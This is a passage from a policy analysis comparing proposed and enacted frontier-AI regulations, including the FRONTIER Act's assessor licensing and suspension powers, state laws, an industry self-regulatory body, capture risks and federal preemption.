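1. The developer gives the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including information about models it uses only internally.
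2. At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time.
3. If the report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do.
4. Within another seven days, the assessor gives its opinion on whether this is enough.
5. The developer sends the department a summary and the assessor's opinion within 30 days of the original report.

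The tests stay flexible because each firm applying for an assessor's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The department must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. An assessor can also lose its licence if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives assessors a reason to report problems even though developers choose and pay them.

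If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple in the six months between reports. The bill partly allows for this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if new capabilities invalidate an earlier finding.

The legal test is also vague. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Competent assessors could easily disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

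A bad report doesn't automatically stop a release, but an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and later for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison. Developers that deny access or miss a deadline can face fines of up to $1 million a day.

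The bill would also limit these powers. A developer could demand a hearing, which would have to produce a decision within 30 days, and could challenge a final order in court. This procedure would be the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to state their grounds and the conditions for lifting the order, so a developer would know what to fix, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the June 2026 shutdown. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as an ordinary national security concern.

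### Stalled bills and Anthropic's proposals

Congress has passed none of this. As of 17 September, none of the approved bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

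On the day company executives signed the voluntary White House Accord, a Republican objection stopped a bill on mandatory review from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It was one of two AI safety bills that Republicans kept from being fast-tracked that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single senator can block this kind of fast-track request, so the failure doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

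Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring a court ruling first would protect developers from arbitrary shutdowns, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considered the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension takes effect before a judge reviews it.

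Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more demanding legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and allow the government to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This could give evaluators time to examine the model before it speeds up further research. Most voluntary testing focuses on the public release, which may come later.

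### An industry body with legal powers

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in the summer of 2026 for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). This body could be a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private, industry-funded body with legal powers over its members.

American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of the rules and can overturn penalties.

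A similar body for AI could pay industry salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. Its own staff would test the models, and it could fine a developer that failed or take away its right to sell them. Compulsory membership and government supervision would avoid the main weaknesses of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

The comparison with finance is imperfect. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily control it. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten important members, each with a large say over its budget and rules. American courts may also limit the AI body's powers. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body might similarly have to wait for government review before expelling a member.

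| Design | Enforceability | Speed of guidance | Reach | Flexibility and stringency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Yearly recommendations; changes need a new law | Large developers active in the state | Companies write their own rules and must follow them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | A state office can issue rules | Much the same as California | Like SB 53, but officials can add detail |
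| Illinois law | Same fines as New York | Yearly audit reports from 2028 | Much the same as California | Companies write the framework; outsiders check it |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's regulator | Compelled access and release conditions | Could set conditions model by model | Developers launching in the UK | Potentially both flexible and strict |
| FRONTIER Act | Daily fines; emergency suspensions | First federal rules due within 180 days | Strictest for the very largest companies | Assessors update their methods; the risk test is vague |
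| Anthropic's draft | The government must convince a court | Not settled | Frontier developers | Flexible, with a high bar for blocking a model |
| Amodei's November plan | Power to block risky training | Tests during a wait of 60–90 days | Frontier developers | Strict, including on internal use |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Fines or expulsion, if the law allows | Fast, unless the government must approve each change | All developers required to join | Flexible; stringency depends on who controls it |

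### Capture by large companies

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The fear is that leading developers will shape the law to burden their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford auditors and large legal teams, but a start-up may not be able to.

Because of the thresholds, this objection mostly does not apply to small companies. A start-up with revenues of $20 million would be exempt from most duties in the three state laws and would not have to hire an assessor under the FRONTIER Act. But a fast-growing challenger could cross the thresholds long before it has Google's resources.

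The evidence that laws become milder on their way to adoption is stronger. California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90%. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' similar laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company has good reason to support a national standard it can already meet, though none of this proves that companies wrote the laws.

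Companies and governments also hire from the same small pool of experts. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer moved to Anthropic, an adviser moved to OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives incident reports. Banning such moves would do more harm than good, because both companies and governments need the expertise. Publishing audit reports and disclosing who funds the assessors would at least help outsiders notice when a check is suspiciously lenient.

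### Losing the trust that brings deep access

Companies sometimes show voluntary evaluators such as METR more than a law could easily compel them to. If a conversation with an evaluator could lead to a suspension, the company's lawyers might want to attend, and its engineers might volunteer less information.

One solution is to separate testing from enforcement. American aviation has done this since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of safety problems because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In the UK, AISI could keep its close relationships with developers and give a new regulator only those findings above an agreed level of danger. The FRONTIER Act does less to protect candour, since its assessors send every report to the government and the developer at the same time.

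The objection also assumes that voluntary testing is free from threats, which already looked doubtful in the United States after the shutdown of June 2026. Developers might be more open under a law with clear grounds for suspension than under a voluntary system in which they can't predict what officials will do with a bad result. Companies could also still offer evaluators more than the law requires.

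### Conflicts between state and federal law

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits could make it risky for a state to invest in enforcement. Developers complain that 50 different laws would be expensive to follow.

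The differences between the states are small so far because New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. The engrossed Illinois bill would let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal law. This would reduce duplication while keeping the state's protections if Congress does nothing.

Most federal proposals would instead override state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In return, state attorneys general could receive federal reports and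 sue developers under the federal law.

It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare existing laws. If it didn't, the override would apparently take effect at once, while the federal duties to publish frameworks and hire auditors would start up to a year later. The duty to hire a licensed assessor would start even later, up to a year after the first suitable firm gets a licence. In that case, California would have to stop enforcing its frameworks before federal ones replaced them. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying each part of the override until the corresponding federal duty begins.
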